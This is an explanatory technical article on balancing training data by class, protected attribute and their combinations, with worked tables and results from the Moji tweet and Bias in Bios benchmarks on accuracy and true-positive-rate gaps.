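# Balancing training data by class, by protected attribute and by their combinations: when each equalises error rates and when it does not

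## What can be balanced: classes, groups and their combinations

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. It may sort photographs into "blond" and "not blond", or job applications into "qualified" and "unqualified". Developers train the program on examples whose correct category they already know, and it adjusts its internal numbers until most of its answers match. The correct category, which the program has to predict, is called the class and written Y.

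When the examples concern people, a second variable matters, the protected attribute A. This is a characteristic, such as sex or race, across which a classifier's performance should not differ. All examples with the same value of A, such as all the women, form a group, whatever their class.

Data balancing changes the make-up of the training set so that common kinds of example do not outweigh rare ones. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, note that practitioners usually regard it as a straightforward remedy. "Balanced" has several meanings, and a training set can be balanced in one sense but not in another. For example, it can have equal numbers of women and men, and equal numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants, while most of the qualified applicants are men. A classifier can then learn to treat signs of being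 a man as signs of being qualified, and it will make different mistakes about men and women.

With two classes and two groups, a two-by-two table of counts shows the whole situation. Here is an invented one, for 900 job applications:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 160 | 20 | 180 |
| Unqualified | 240 | 480 | 720 |
| Total | 400 | 500 | 900 |

Each of the four inner entries is a cell, which is one combination of class and group, such as "qualified and female". (Many papers call a cell a "group" or "subgroup".) Among the men, the odds of being qualified are 160 to 240, or 2 to 3. Among the women they are 20 to 480, or 1 to 24. The odds ratio is the men's odds divided by the women's, which is 16. It also equals the product of the two cells on one diagonal divided by the product of the other two, (160 × 480) / (20 × 240) = 16. As *Measuring Dependence between Events*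 (2024) sets out, the odds ratio equals 1 exactly when the two variables are independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other.

### The kinds of balance

Class balance means equal totals per class. An engineer can achieve it by subsampling, which means discarding examples at random. This keeps all 180 qualified applicants and a quarter of the unqualified ones, about 60 men and 120 women. Group balance means equal totals per group, so subsampling removes 100 of the original 500 women, on average 4 qualified and 96 unqualified. Both are forms of marginal balance, so called because the totals appear in the margins of the table, and an engineer can impose both at once.

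Conditional balance requires as many women as men among the qualified and among the unqualified, but the two classes may differ in size. Joint balance requires only that class and attribute be independent, so both the classes and the groups may differ in size. Its strict form, equal-cell balance, also requires all four combinations of class and attribute to be the same size.

The next table shows how many of the 900 applications an engineer can keep under each target. For class balance, group balance and the two together, the engineer discards applications at random within a class or a group, regardless of cell, so the counts are averages. Choosing by cell could equalise both the class totals and the group totals with 360 applications, in cells of 160, 20, 20 and 160, but the odds ratio would rise to 64. In the row for joint balance, the classes and groups keep their original proportions.

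| Target | Qualified men | Qualified women | Unqualified men | Unqualified women | Kept | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 20 | 240 | 480 | 900 | 16 |
| Class balance | 160 | 20 | 60 | 120 | 360 | 16 |
| Group balance | 160 | 16 | 240 | 384 | 800 | 16 |
| Class and group balance | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 200 | 16 |
| Conditional balance | 20 | 20 | 240 | 240 | 520 | 1 |
| Joint balance | 16 | 20 | 64 | 80 | 180 | 1 |
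| Equal-cell balance | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 1 |

Equal-cell balance satisfies every other definition in the table. Conditional balance implies group balance and independence, but not class balance. *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) points out that conditional balance and equal-cell balance are the same if the classes are already the same size. That paper uses "joint balance" to mean equal cells, whereas Schrouff and colleagues use it to mean independence, which is the sense used here.

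Balancing the classes can also change the proportions of the groups. Men made up 44% of the original applications and make up 61% of the class-balanced sample, because most of the discarded applicants were women. Let p be the share of qualified examples, and let q₁ and q₀ be the shares of men among the qualified and the unqualified. Class balancing changes the overall share of men by (1/2 − p)(q₁ − q₀), which here is 0.3 × 0.56, or about 17 percentage points. Schrouff and colleagues describe a case in which the two groups start out equal in size. A quarter of the examples are positive, and one group contains all of these and a third of the negatives. That group's share of the data rises from half to two thirds after class balancing.

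### Even totals leave one number free

Suppose that the engineer has evened out both sets of totals. Written as shares of the whole, each row and each column now adds up to 1/2. If the cell for qualified men holds a share of 1/4 + d, the cell for qualified women must hold 1/4 − d to complete the row. The cell for unqualified men must hold 1/4 − d as well, to complete the column, and 1/4 + d remains for unqualified women:

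| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 1/4 + d | 1/4 − d |
| Unqualified | 1/4 − d | 1/4 + d |

The totals do not determine d. Since no share can be negative, d can be anywhere from −1/4 to 1/4. At d = 0 the cells are equal, and class and group are independent. At d = 1/4 every man is qualified and no woman is, though both totals are still 50/50. Fontana, Perrone and Rapallo (2026), in *Characterization of multi-way binary tables with uniform margins and fixed correlations*, show that the ordinary correlation coefficient of such a table is four times the first cell's share, minus one, or 4d.

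In the invented example, randomly discarding applications within classes and groups to balance both totals gives cells of 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%, so d is 0.15 and the correlation is 0.6. The correlation in the original 900 applications was only 0.45, so balancing the totals raised it, although the odds ratio did not change. Han and colleagues used a real training set of tweets with the same four percentages, in which the two variables were race and sentiment.

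Uneven totals limit how large a correlation can get and can hide a strong association. Perrone, Fontana and Rapallo (2024), in *Multi-way contingency tables with uniform margins*, illustrate this with a table of smallpox patients at a hospital in Sheffield, which the statistician Udny Yule discussed in 1912. Of 4,703 patients, 3,951 had been vaccinated and recovered, far more than in the other three cells combined. The odds ratio between vaccination and recovery is 19.47. When the totals are made even and the odds ratio is unchanged, the association is plain: the cells for vaccinated patients who recovered and unvaccinated patients who did not are each 0.41, and the other two are each 0.09.

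Their formula also gives d directly. Write ω for the odds ratio. The only two-by-two table with 50/50 totals and that odds ratio has √ω / (2(1 + √ω)) in each of the two cells on the main diagonal. Subtracting 1/4 yields

d = (√ω − 1) / (4(√ω + 1)).

For ω = 16 this is 3/20, or 0.15, as before. The four original counts are therefore enough to calculate, before training, how much dependence will remain once random discarding within classes and groups has made the class totals equal and the group totals equal.

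### Class weights and group weights cannot remove the link

Discarding three quarters of one class at random has, on average, the same effect on the table as multiplying that class's row by 1/4. Giving women double weight multiplies their column by 2. So any sequence of class balancing and group balancing is equivalent to multiplying each row by one class weight and each column by one group weight.

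Call the four original counts n₁₁, n₁₂, n₂₁ and n₂₂, the class weights r₁ and r₂, and the group weights c₁ and c₂. None of the weights is zero. The new odds ratio is

(r₁c₁n₁₁ × r₂c₂n₂₂) / (r₁c₂n₁₂ × r₂c₁n₂₁) = (n₁₁ × n₂₂) / (n₁₂ × n₂₁).

Each of the four weights appears once in the numerator of the odds ratio and once in the denominator, so they all cancel. *Measuring Dependence between Events* traces this argument to Yule's paper of 1912. Class and group are independent only if the odds ratio is 1. If the training data start with an odds ratio of 16, it stays at 16 whatever class weights and group weights are chosen, so these weights cannot make class and group independent.

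Conversely, if all cells are positive, two tables with the same odds ratio differ only by a rescaling of rows and columns, as *Identifying treatment effects on categorical outcomes in IV models* (2025) explains. Class and group weights can therefore turn a table with an odds ratio of 16 into any other table with that odds ratio, but into no others. Larger tables have several odds ratios, and row and column weights change none of them. With ten classes and two groups, there are nine.

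The standard way to find the weights is iterative proportional fitting, which scales the rows to their target totals, then the columns, then the rows again. For the 900 applications, the target is 450 in every row and column. Scaling the rows gives 400 qualified men, 50 qualified women, 150 unqualified men and 300 unqualified women. The classes are now even, but the group totals are 550 men and 350 women. Scaling the columns evens the groups but moves the class totals to about 392 and 508. The corrections shrink with each round, and the table settles at 360, 90, 90 and 360. The final weights are 2.25 for the qualified and 0.375 for the unqualified, multiplied by 1 for men and 2 for women. *Consistent Segregation Metrics* (2025) uses this method to even the totals of another two-by-two table in a worked example on job segregation, and the odds ratio is about 12 both before and after. Survey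 statisticians value the method because it preserves the association between rows and columns, so an engineer who wants to remove that association needs a different method.

### Weights for single cells

What works is a weight that depends on the combination. Schrouff and colleagues define joint balance by giving each example the weight

P(Y)P(A) / P(Y,A),

where P(Y) is the share of its class in the training data, P(A) the share of its group, and P(Y,A) the share of its cell. The numerator is the share that the cell would have if class and group were independent. The weight is therefore above 1 for cells that are rarer than independence implies and below 1 for those that are more common.

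Qualified women account for 20 of the 900 applications. If qualification were independent of sex, there would be 180 × 500 / 900 = 100 of them, so each one gets a weight of 5. Qualified men get 0.5, unqualified men 1.33 and unqualified women 0.83. The weighted counts are 80 qualified men, 100 qualified women, 320 unqualified men and 400 unqualified women. The totals stay at 180 qualified, 720 unqualified, 400 men and 500 women, but the odds of being qualified are now 1 to 4 for both sexes. These four weights cannot be split into a class factor and a group factor, because weights built that way have an odds ratio of 1, while these have an odds ratio of 1/16, which cancels the odds ratio of 16 in the data.

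For conditional balance, Han and colleagues weight each cell so that the groups count equally within a class and each class keeps its share of the whole. In the example, the cells then count as 90, 90, 360 and 360. Equal-cell balance weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its cell, so all cells count as 225 and each of the 20 qualified women has a weight of 11.25. All of these schemes require the protected attribute of every training example. Class balancing does not, which is a good part of why it is so common.

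A second protected attribute brings back the original problem, because balancing each attribute against class can leave their combinations unbalanced. Suppose the qualified applicants are half white men and half Black women, and an equal number of unqualified applicants are half Black men and half white women. Sex and race are each independent of class, and all the totals are even, but together the two attributes determine class completely. Fontana and colleagues prove more generally that, with three or more binary variables, even totals and a fixed correlation for every pair still allow many different tables. Han and colleagues suggest treating each combination of attributes as a group, but k binary attributes make 2ᵏ groups, so some cells will soon be nearly empty as k grows.

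### Measuring unequal errors

Whether any of this matters depends on the mistakes that the trained classifier makes, and a single accuracy figure per group can conceal them. Suppose that a classifier faces a test set with 100 applicants in each cell:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and accepted | 90 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Unqualified, but accepted | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

The classifier is correct for 170 of the 200 men and 170 of the 200 women, so its accuracy is 85% for both groups. But it rejects 25% of qualified women and only 10% of qualified men.

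The true positive rate is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier labels as positive. Here it is 90% for men and 75% for women, a true positive rate gap of 15 percentage points. Han and colleagues concentrate on this gap because the positive class often represents an advantage, such as a job or a loan. With more than two classes, they compute the gap for each class and take the root mean square of the gaps. Equalised odds is a stricter condition that requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, which is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier wrongly labels as positive. The example meets neither requirement, since the false positive rates also differ, at 20% and 5%.

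Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all cells. In this established name, "group" means cell, as it does in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). The four cells here have accuracies of 90%, 75%, 80% and 95%, so worst-group accuracy is 75%. It does not measure equality, because it would still be 75% if the classifier accepted only 75 of the qualified men and 5 of the unqualified men, which would satisfy equalised odds perfectly.

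As an extreme case, suppose a classifier uses only the applicant's sex. In the original 900 applications, most men and most women are unqualified, so its best rule is to reject everybody. This rule is useless, but the true positive rate is zero for both sexes, so there is no gap. If class weights and group weights are used to even out both totals, four in five men in the weighted data are qualified and four in five women are not. The best rule then accepts every man and rejects every woman, which makes the true positive rate gap 100 points. Training accuracy does not reveal this difference, because each rule is correct on about 80% of its training data.

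Real classifiers use better evidence than that, and they rarely receive the applicant's sex as an input. They can often infer it from a proxy, which is another feature that carries information about the protected attribute, such as a first name. Suppose that sex can be fully recovered from proxies and that the remaining evidence has the same distribution for both sexes within each class. The most accurate estimate of the odds for a man is then 16 times the estimate for a woman with the same remaining evidence, both in the original data and in any version with class weights and group weights. After joint balancing the factor is 1. Joint balancing therefore removes this cause of unequal errors, but errors can still be unequal for other reasons, for instance when a third factor is tied to the class.

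### Three ways to carry it out

Subsampling discards examples from the large cells or classes. Upsampling draws examples from the small ones more often, so the same example recurs during training. Reweighting keeps the sample unchanged and multiplies each example's contribution to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, but Youbi Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" to mean changing the probability of drawing an example, which is closer to upsampling. Given the same target balance, all three methods are meant to minimise the same average loss, so in theory they are interchangeable.

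With finite data they differ. Subsampling is quick but can discard most of the data. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs on which researchers train classifiers to recognise blond hair. The version that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tabulate has 162,770 training images, of which only 1,387 show blond men. Its odds ratio is about 15, close to that of the invented table. Subsampling to equal cells would leave 5,548 images, about 3% of the total. Upsampling and reweighting keep every image, but they rely heavily on a few examples, which a large model can memorise.

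Youbi Idrissi and colleagues show the difference on artificial data. Each example has one feature that reliably indicates the class, one that merely correlates with it in the training set, and 1,200 features of noise. A model trained without balancing relied on the correlated feature and used the noise to memorise the exceptions. When the cells were subsampled to equal size, the model learned the reliable feature. Balancing the cells by drawing examples from rare cells more often also worked, but only if training stopped at the right moment, because accuracy on the worst cell declined as training went on.

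## Tweets with balanced totals and skewed combinations

Randomly balancing both totals of the 900 invented applications left cells of 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%. Moji, a set of tweets that researchers often use to test fairness methods, has the same four percentages by design. The classifier predicts whether a tweet is happy or sad. The protected attribute is the tweet's dialect, African American English or Standard American English, which is an imperfect proxy for the author's race. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), the source of the tweets, points out that not all African Americans speak African American English and not all its speakers are African American.

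Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, turned the tweets into a classification task and labelled them automatically. A statistical model inferred the dialect from the tweet's words and the author's location, and they kept only tweets on which the model was more than 80% confident. They labelled sentiment using lists of positive and negative emojis, then deleted the emojis from the text. When they checked their classifier's mistakes by hand, they found that many of the misclassified tweets were ambiguous.

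Han and colleagues trained on 100,000 of these tweets:

| | African American English | Standard American English | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Sad | 10,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

The test set has 8,000 tweets, 2,000 for each combination of sentiment and dialect, so dialect gives no information about sentiment there. Han and colleagues turned the text into numbers with DeepMoji, a network already trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. They left DeepMoji fixed and trained only a small network on its output.

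### Results of balancing the cells

Since Moji's totals are already even, conditional balance and equal-cell balance have the same target of 25% in each cell. Han and colleagues reached it in two ways. Reweighting counts each tweet in a small cell four times as much as one in a large cell. Subsampling keeps 10,000 tweets per cell and discards the other 60,000.

The gap in the next table is the root mean square of the gaps for happy and for sad tweets, averaged over five training runs.

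| Training | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.59 | 30.96 |
| Joint balance by reweighting | 74.01 | 21.48 |
| Joint balance by subsampling | 71.90 | 23.24 |

The first gap is probably a misprint for 40.96. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) report an ordinary model with the same accuracy, 71.59%, and gaps of 31.81 points in true positive rates and 48.41 in true negative rates. The root mean square of those two gaps is 40.96. For the three other methods that appear in both papers, the same calculation reproduces the published gap to within 0.01. Later runs on the same data also gave an ordinary model a gap of about 40. However, a larger ordinary network in the balancing paper has a gap of 31.4, which is evidence against a misprint. If 40.96 is correct, reweighting removed nearly half of the gap; if the printed figure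 is correct, it removed about a third.

### How the skew moves the cut-off

A small example shows why balancing the cells can improve accuracy and equality together. Suppose the wording of a tweet is summarised by one number, x. Among happy tweets, x follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, written N(1,1), and among sad tweets it follows N(−1,1). These distributions are the same in both dialects. The dialects are equally common, but 80% of tweets in the first are happy, compared with 20% in the second.

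The logarithm of the ratio between the two curves at x is

−(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x.

By Bayes' rule, the log odds that a tweet is happy are therefore 2x plus the log odds of happiness in its dialect. The most accurate rule answers "happy" when this sum is above zero, which means when

x > −½ ln(odds of happiness in the dialect).

These odds are 4 in the first dialect and 1/4 in the second, so the cut-offs are −0.69 and +0.69:

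| | Cut-off | Happy tweets recognised | Sad tweets recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dialect | −0.69 | 95.5% | 62.1% |
| Second dialect | +0.69 | 62.1% | 95.5% |

The gap is 33.4 points in each class. The rule is still the right one for the training data, where it is correct on 88.8% of tweets, but its accuracy falls to 78.8% on test data with equal cells. Joint balance sets the odds to 1 in both dialects, which moves both cut-offs to 0. The classifier then correctly classifies 84.1% of the tweets in every cell, so its accuracy on the equal-cell test data is also 84.1%. On test data with the original skew, joint balance would lower accuracy by 4.7 points.

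If the dialect cannot be inferred from the input, the model has to use one cut-off for all tweets. Half of them are happy, so the best cut-off is 0 and there is no gap, although the training data are as skewed as before. In this example, the skew causes unequal errors only when the input contains a proxy for the group. Tweets do contain one, since Elazar and Goldberg could recover the dialect from DeepMoji's output 84.7% of the time, and *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* reports a figure of 92%. In the example, a clue to the dialect that is right 92% of the time in each class produces a gap of 22.5 points.

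### A model that receives the dialect as an input

Han and colleagues also built a gated model that receives each tweet's true dialect label during training and prediction. It has one sub-network shared by all tweets and one for each dialect. The label selects the dialect sub-network, and the final layer combines its output with the shared sub-network's output.

| Training of the gated model | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
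|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.82 | 65.20 |
| Joint balance by reweighting | 74.89 | 13.77 |
| Joint balance by subsampling | 72.49 | 16.33 |

Knowing the dialect made the gap far worse on skewed cells and smaller on balanced ones. The shifted cut-offs account for most of the increase on skewed cells. Tweets carry weaker evidence of sentiment than the bell curves above, and the weaker the evidence, the further the odds in each dialect move the cut-offs. With means of m and −m, the cut-offs for skewed cells lie at −ln(4)/(2m) and +ln(4)/(2m). Setting m to 0.67 gives 75% accuracy on balanced cells, about what the gated model reached. The skewed cut-offs are then about −1.03 and +1.03, and the true positive rates are 96% and 36%. The resulting gap of 60 points and accuracy of 66% on an even test set are close to the 65.20 and 64.82% that Han and colleagues measured.

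The prediction is less precise for the ordinary network, which has to infer the dialect. The same calculation gives a gap of 28 points if the clue is right 85% of the time and 42 points if it is right 92% of the time.

The gated model can also be adjusted after training. Han and colleagues blended the two dialect sub-networks of the version trained on skewed cells, choosing the proportions on held-out tweets to make the gap small. This gave a gap of 7.06 points at 73.54% accuracy, the smallest gap on Moji in the paper, without balancing the training data. The sub-network for the opposite dialect received 64% of the weight for tweets in one group and 99% in the other. This blend still requires the dialect label of every new tweet. An equal blend does not, but its gap was 30.23 points.

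### Varying the skew

Moji is useful for controlled tests because researchers can choose the skew. *Null It Out* (2020) and *Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning* (Subramanian, Rahimi and colleagues, 2021) both trained ordinary classifiers on versions with equal totals for each sentiment and each dialect, but increasingly uneven combinations of the two. The table's first column is the share of happy tweets that are in African American English, which is also the share of sad tweets that are in Standard American English.

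| Share | Gap, *Null It Out* | Accuracy, same | Gap, Subramanian and colleagues | F-score, same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 76 | 13 | 76 |
| 60% | 29 | 78 | 21 | 76 |
| 70% | 38 | 81 | 30 | 74 |
| 80% | 45 | 84 | 39 | 72 |

The two gap columns are not directly comparable, because Subramanian and colleagues take the plain average of the gaps in true positive and true negative rates. Both gaps rise steeply with the skew, although every row has the same totals. Performance falls with the skew in Subramanian and colleagues' results because they tested on even cells, where using dialect as a clue lowers accuracy. In *Null It Out*, accuracy rises with the skew, which the cut-off calculation would predict if the test tweets were as skewed as the training tweets.

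In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2022) varied the share from 20% to 80% and compared ordinary training with eight remedies. The ordinary model's gap varied greatly, while reweighting and subsampling to equalise the cells gave similar results across that range. They then kept dialect and sentiment independent and varied the share of happy tweets from 20% to 80%. The gap stayed between about 10 and 18 points for all methods, so uneven classes had little effect on it when dialect and class were independent.

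When class and dialect are dependent, correcting only the classes can widen the gap between dialects. Subramanian and colleagues made 90% of the tweets happy and kept the 80/20 skew within each class. Ordinary training had a gap of 30 points. A method that gives rare classes more weight and a wider margin raised the F-score from 74 to 79, but the gap grew to 38. The same method with weights for each cell instead of each class had a gap of 16 and an F-score of 75. As with the job applications, the gap probably grew because dialect becomes a more useful clue once class weights penalise answering "happy" to nearly everything.

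Methods designed to erase the dialect from the encoded text, without rebalancing the cells, also perform poorly when the skew is strong. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022) reports low sentiment accuracy for two of them at 70% and 80% skew. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022), one method achieved its small gap at 80% skew only with a nearly random classifier. Balancing the cells, by contrast, raised accuracy on Moji's even test set.

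### The gap that balancing leaves

In the bell-curve example, joint balance removes the whole gap. On the real tweets more than 20 points remained, but part of that came from how Han and colleagues trained the network. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) repeated the experiment on the same split and found gaps of 14.70 points with reweighting and 14.96 with subsampling, at about 76% accuracy. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* the gaps were 13.8 and 13.1. The data and the balancing target were the same, but *Systematic Evaluation* used a learning rate of 0.003, at least thirty times the rates that Han and colleagues used for their balanced models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *fairlib*, likewise found that more systematic tuning improved on published results for several fairness methods. A larger network made almost no difference, as the balanced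 model of Han and colleagues still had a gap of 20.9 points with 3.7 times as many parameters.

That leaves 13 to 15 points to explain. Weighting probably isn't the cause, because ordinary training on cells that were even from the start left gaps of 13 and 19 points. Smaller gaps are also possible with the encoded tweets. A method in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* that penalises differences in loss between the dialects within each class reduced the gap to 10.83 points, at 75% accuracy. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) reports 8.6 points at about the same accuracy, using a method that makes the classifier's internal encoding more independent of the encoding in a second network trained to predict dialect.

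Han and colleagues also tried overcorrecting, so that only 40% of the happy training tweets were in African American English. The gap fell to 11.3 points with reweighting and 11.8 with subsampling, while accuracy stayed within about half a point of its level under joint balance. This is some evidence that, even after joint balance, the model predicts "happy" too often for African American English. If the model were instead less accurate on both happy and sad tweets in one dialect, overcorrection would have narrowed the gap in one class and widened it in the other, and the root mean square would not have fallen.

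DeepMoji is one possible source of this tilt. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn sorted its original 64 emoji predictions into happy and sad without training on the skewed tweets. This crude classifier was 61.44% accurate. Its true positive rates for the two dialects differed by only 0.52 points, but its true negative rates differed by 17.97. Elazar and Goldberg note that the use of some emojis correlates closely with demographic attributes, so DeepMoji may have learned such a link from its own training data.

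The bell curves show how that would survive balancing. If the encoding pushes every tweet in the first dialect up by 0.2 and every tweet in the second down by 0.2, a classifier with even cells and a single cut-off at 0 recognises 88.5% of happy tweets in the first dialect and 78.8% in the second. A model that knows the dialect can undo the shift by placing its cut-offs at +0.2 and −0.2. This would explain why the gated model had the smaller gap once the cells were balanced, and why overcorrecting to 40% did not help it, as Han and colleagues found. The explanation remains a conjecture until someone retrains the encoder itself on balanced tweets. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* offers weak support at best. It lists a balanced gated model at 9.9 points with a fine-tuned encoder and 13.8 with a fixed one, but it takes both figures from earlier work and names the encoder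 as BERT, while noting elsewhere that the Moji encodings depend on DeepMoji, a different encoder.

Han and colleagues point to differences in language use between groups, which can cause bias even in balanced data, but they cite other work for this and did not test it on Moji. The labels could also contribute if emojis indicate sentiment less reliably in one dialect, but Elazar and Goldberg did not break down the ambiguous tweets by dialect. Dialect also affects newer systems that were not trained on Moji's skewed cells. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, missed joy in African American English 3.5 to 4 times as often as in general American English. That error is in the opposite direction to the tilt in Moji, so it cannot explain the gap that remains there.

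## Predicting occupations from biographies: three balancing targets compared

Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies from the web, can be used to compare group balance, conditional balance and equal-cell balance. Its 28 classes vary widely in size, and the share of women in each ranges from 10% to 93%. Moji is unsuitable for this comparison because its totals are already even.

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built a dataset of 397,340 biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for lines that open with a name, followed by "is a" and an occupation, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. They then deleted that first sentence, so a classifier has to infer the occupation from the rest. They took the gender label from pronouns. It is binary and, as they note, leaves out people who are neither men nor women. Han and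 colleagues collected the pages again for their comparison of balancing methods, obtained about 396,000 biographies, and used 65% of them for training.

*Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* lists the training counts for every occupation. Here are some of them:

| Occupation | Men | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 183 | 2,384 | 92.9% |
| Nurse | 1,127 | 11,189 | 90.8% |
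| Psychologist | 4,530 | 7,415 | 62.1% |
| Physician | 13,492 | 13,156 | 49.4% |
| Professor | 42,130 | 34,618 | 45.1% |
| Surgeon | 7,521 | 1,308 | 14.8% |
| Rapper | 823 | 88 | 9.7% |
| All 28 occupations | 138,780 | 118,698 | 46.1% |

Errors follow this skew. A simple word-counting classifier in the original study recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set, but only 11.6% of those it recognised. For three kinds of text encoding, De-Arteaga and colleagues found correlations of 0.71 to 0.86 across occupations between the share of women and women's advantage in true positive rate. When they removed first names and swapped words such as "he" and "she", between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the encoding.

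### The three objectives

Let n be the number of training examples, n(y) the number in class y, n(a) the number in group a, and n(y,a) the number in their shared cell. L(y,a) is the average loss in that cell. Ordinary training minimises the sum of n(y,a)/n × L(y,a) over all 56 cells, so each cell counts in proportion to its size. With two groups and 28 classes, Han and colleagues' three alternatives are:

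- Group balance: ½ Σ [n(y,a) / n(a)] × L(y,a)
- Conditional balance: ½ Σ [n(y) / n] × L(y,a)
- Equal-cell balance: (1/56) Σ L(y,a)

Dividing each cell's new weight by its original share, n(y,a)/n, gives the weight of a single biography:

| Biography | Group balance | Conditional balance | Equal-cell balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Female professor | 1.08 | 1.11 | 0.13 |
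| Male dietitian | 0.93 | 7.01 | 25.1 |
| Female rapper | 1.08 | 5.18 | 52.2 |

Under conditional balance, the largest weight is 13 times the smallest. Under equal-cell balance, one female rapper counts as much as 479 male professors.

Han and colleagues present a fourth objective of their own, designed for equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates only in the class that brings an advantage, such as "qualified". With two classes, their objective gives qualified men and women equal influence and doesn't change the influence of unqualified men and women. The 900 job applications would then count as 90 qualified men, 90 qualified women, 240 unqualified men and 480 unqualified women. This reduces the odds ratio from 16 to 2, so some dependence between class and sex remains.

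With 28 occupations, no single class is the advantaged one. Han and colleagues therefore treat each occupation in turn as the positive class and the other 27 as negative, and they want equal true positive rates in all 28 comparisons. Every class now receives the correction, n(y) / (2n(y,a)) per example. Multiplying this by the cell's share of the data, n(y,a)/n, gives n(y)/(2n), which is the cell's weight in conditional balance, the name used in the results below.

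Within a cell, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct occupation. Reducing this loss tends to raise the true positive rate, but the link is approximate. Equal weights also do not guarantee equal losses, so a gap in true positive rates can remain if women's biographies in some occupation are harder to classify than men's.

### Accuracy and gaps

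As with the tweets, Han and colleagues trained a small network on fixed encodings, this time from the pretrained language model BERT. The gap is again a root mean square, now over 28 occupations, averaged across five runs.

| Training | Examples | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 257,000 | 82.27 | 15.96 |
| Group balance, reweighting | 257,000 | 82.28 | 15.63 |
| Group balance, subsampling | 237,000 | 82.07 | 15.87 |
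| Conditional balance, reweighting | 257,000 | 75.66 | 13.93 |
| Conditional balance, subsampling | 37,000 | 79.42 | 9.66 |
| Equal-cell balance, reweighting | 257,000 | 74.71 | 7.35 |
| Equal-cell balance, subsampling | 5,000 | 66.08 | 10.85 |

Group balance made no measurable difference. The 0.33-point improvement with reweighting is smaller than the ordinary model's standard deviation between runs (0.51). Women already made up 46.1% of the training set, so there was little to correct and the weights were close to 1. The same two weights apply in every occupation, so they raise women's share of surgeons from 14.8% to 16.9%, slightly closer to half, but also raise their share of nurses from 90.8% to 92.1%, slightly further from half. Group weights never change the odds ratio between occupations, so the odds of being a nurse rather than a surgeon remain 57 times as high for women as for men.

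Balancing within occupations did reduce the gap. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* supports this. Han, Shen and colleagues moved the training set step by step from its original composition to equal cells and then beyond. The ordinary model's gap shrank on the way to equal cells. It grew substantially again when they went further, so that occupations dominated by women became dominated by men and the largest classes became the smallest.

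Balancing raised accuracy on the tweets but not on the biographies, because the test sets differ. Moji's test set has equal cells, but the biographies' test set keeps the original proportions, so a model that ignores them loses useful information. Professors make up 30% of the training set and rappers 0.35%, a ratio of 84 to 1. Equal-cell balance trains the model as if the two were equally common. The model will then assign many ambiguous biographies of professors to rarer occupations, which lowers overall accuracy because professors are so numerous in the test set. Conditional balance keeps the 84 to 1 ratio and changes only the mix of men and women within each occupation.

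Han and colleagues consider subsampling to conditional balance the best compromise between accuracy and the gap. Their score scales the two, gives them equal weight, and measures each model's distance from an imaginary model with the highest accuracy and the smallest gap. Someone who cared only about the gap would choose equal-cell reweighting from this table.

### What small cells cost

Subsampling only removes data, so the smallest cell determines how much remains. Group balance keeps all 118,698 biographies of women and an equal number of men's, for a total of 237,396, or 92% of the original data.

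Subsampling to equal-cell balance cuts each of the 56 cells to 88 biographies, the size of the smallest cell, female rappers. This leaves 4,928 biographies, less than 2% of the training set, and only 176 of the 76,748 professors. Accuracy falls to 66.08%, which is 16.2 points below ordinary training. Reweighting to the same target keeps all the data and lowers accuracy by 7.6 points, so a little over half of the drop from subsampling probably comes from having so few examples. The gap is also larger with subsampling, at 10.85 points against 7.35 with reweighting. A model trained on 88 examples per cell makes more errors of every kind, and they may not fall equally on women and men.

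Conditional balance does not have to discard so much data. Keeping everyone of the rarer gender in each occupation and an equal number of the other would preserve 192,158 biographies, or 75%. Han and colleagues kept 37,000 because they also preserved the relative sizes of the occupations. The most skewed occupation then limits all the others. Only 183 of the 2,567 dietitians are men, so at most 366 dietitians, or 14.3%, can remain. Every other occupation must also shrink to 14.3%, even physicians, who were already nearly balanced by gender, which leaves about 36,700 biographies.

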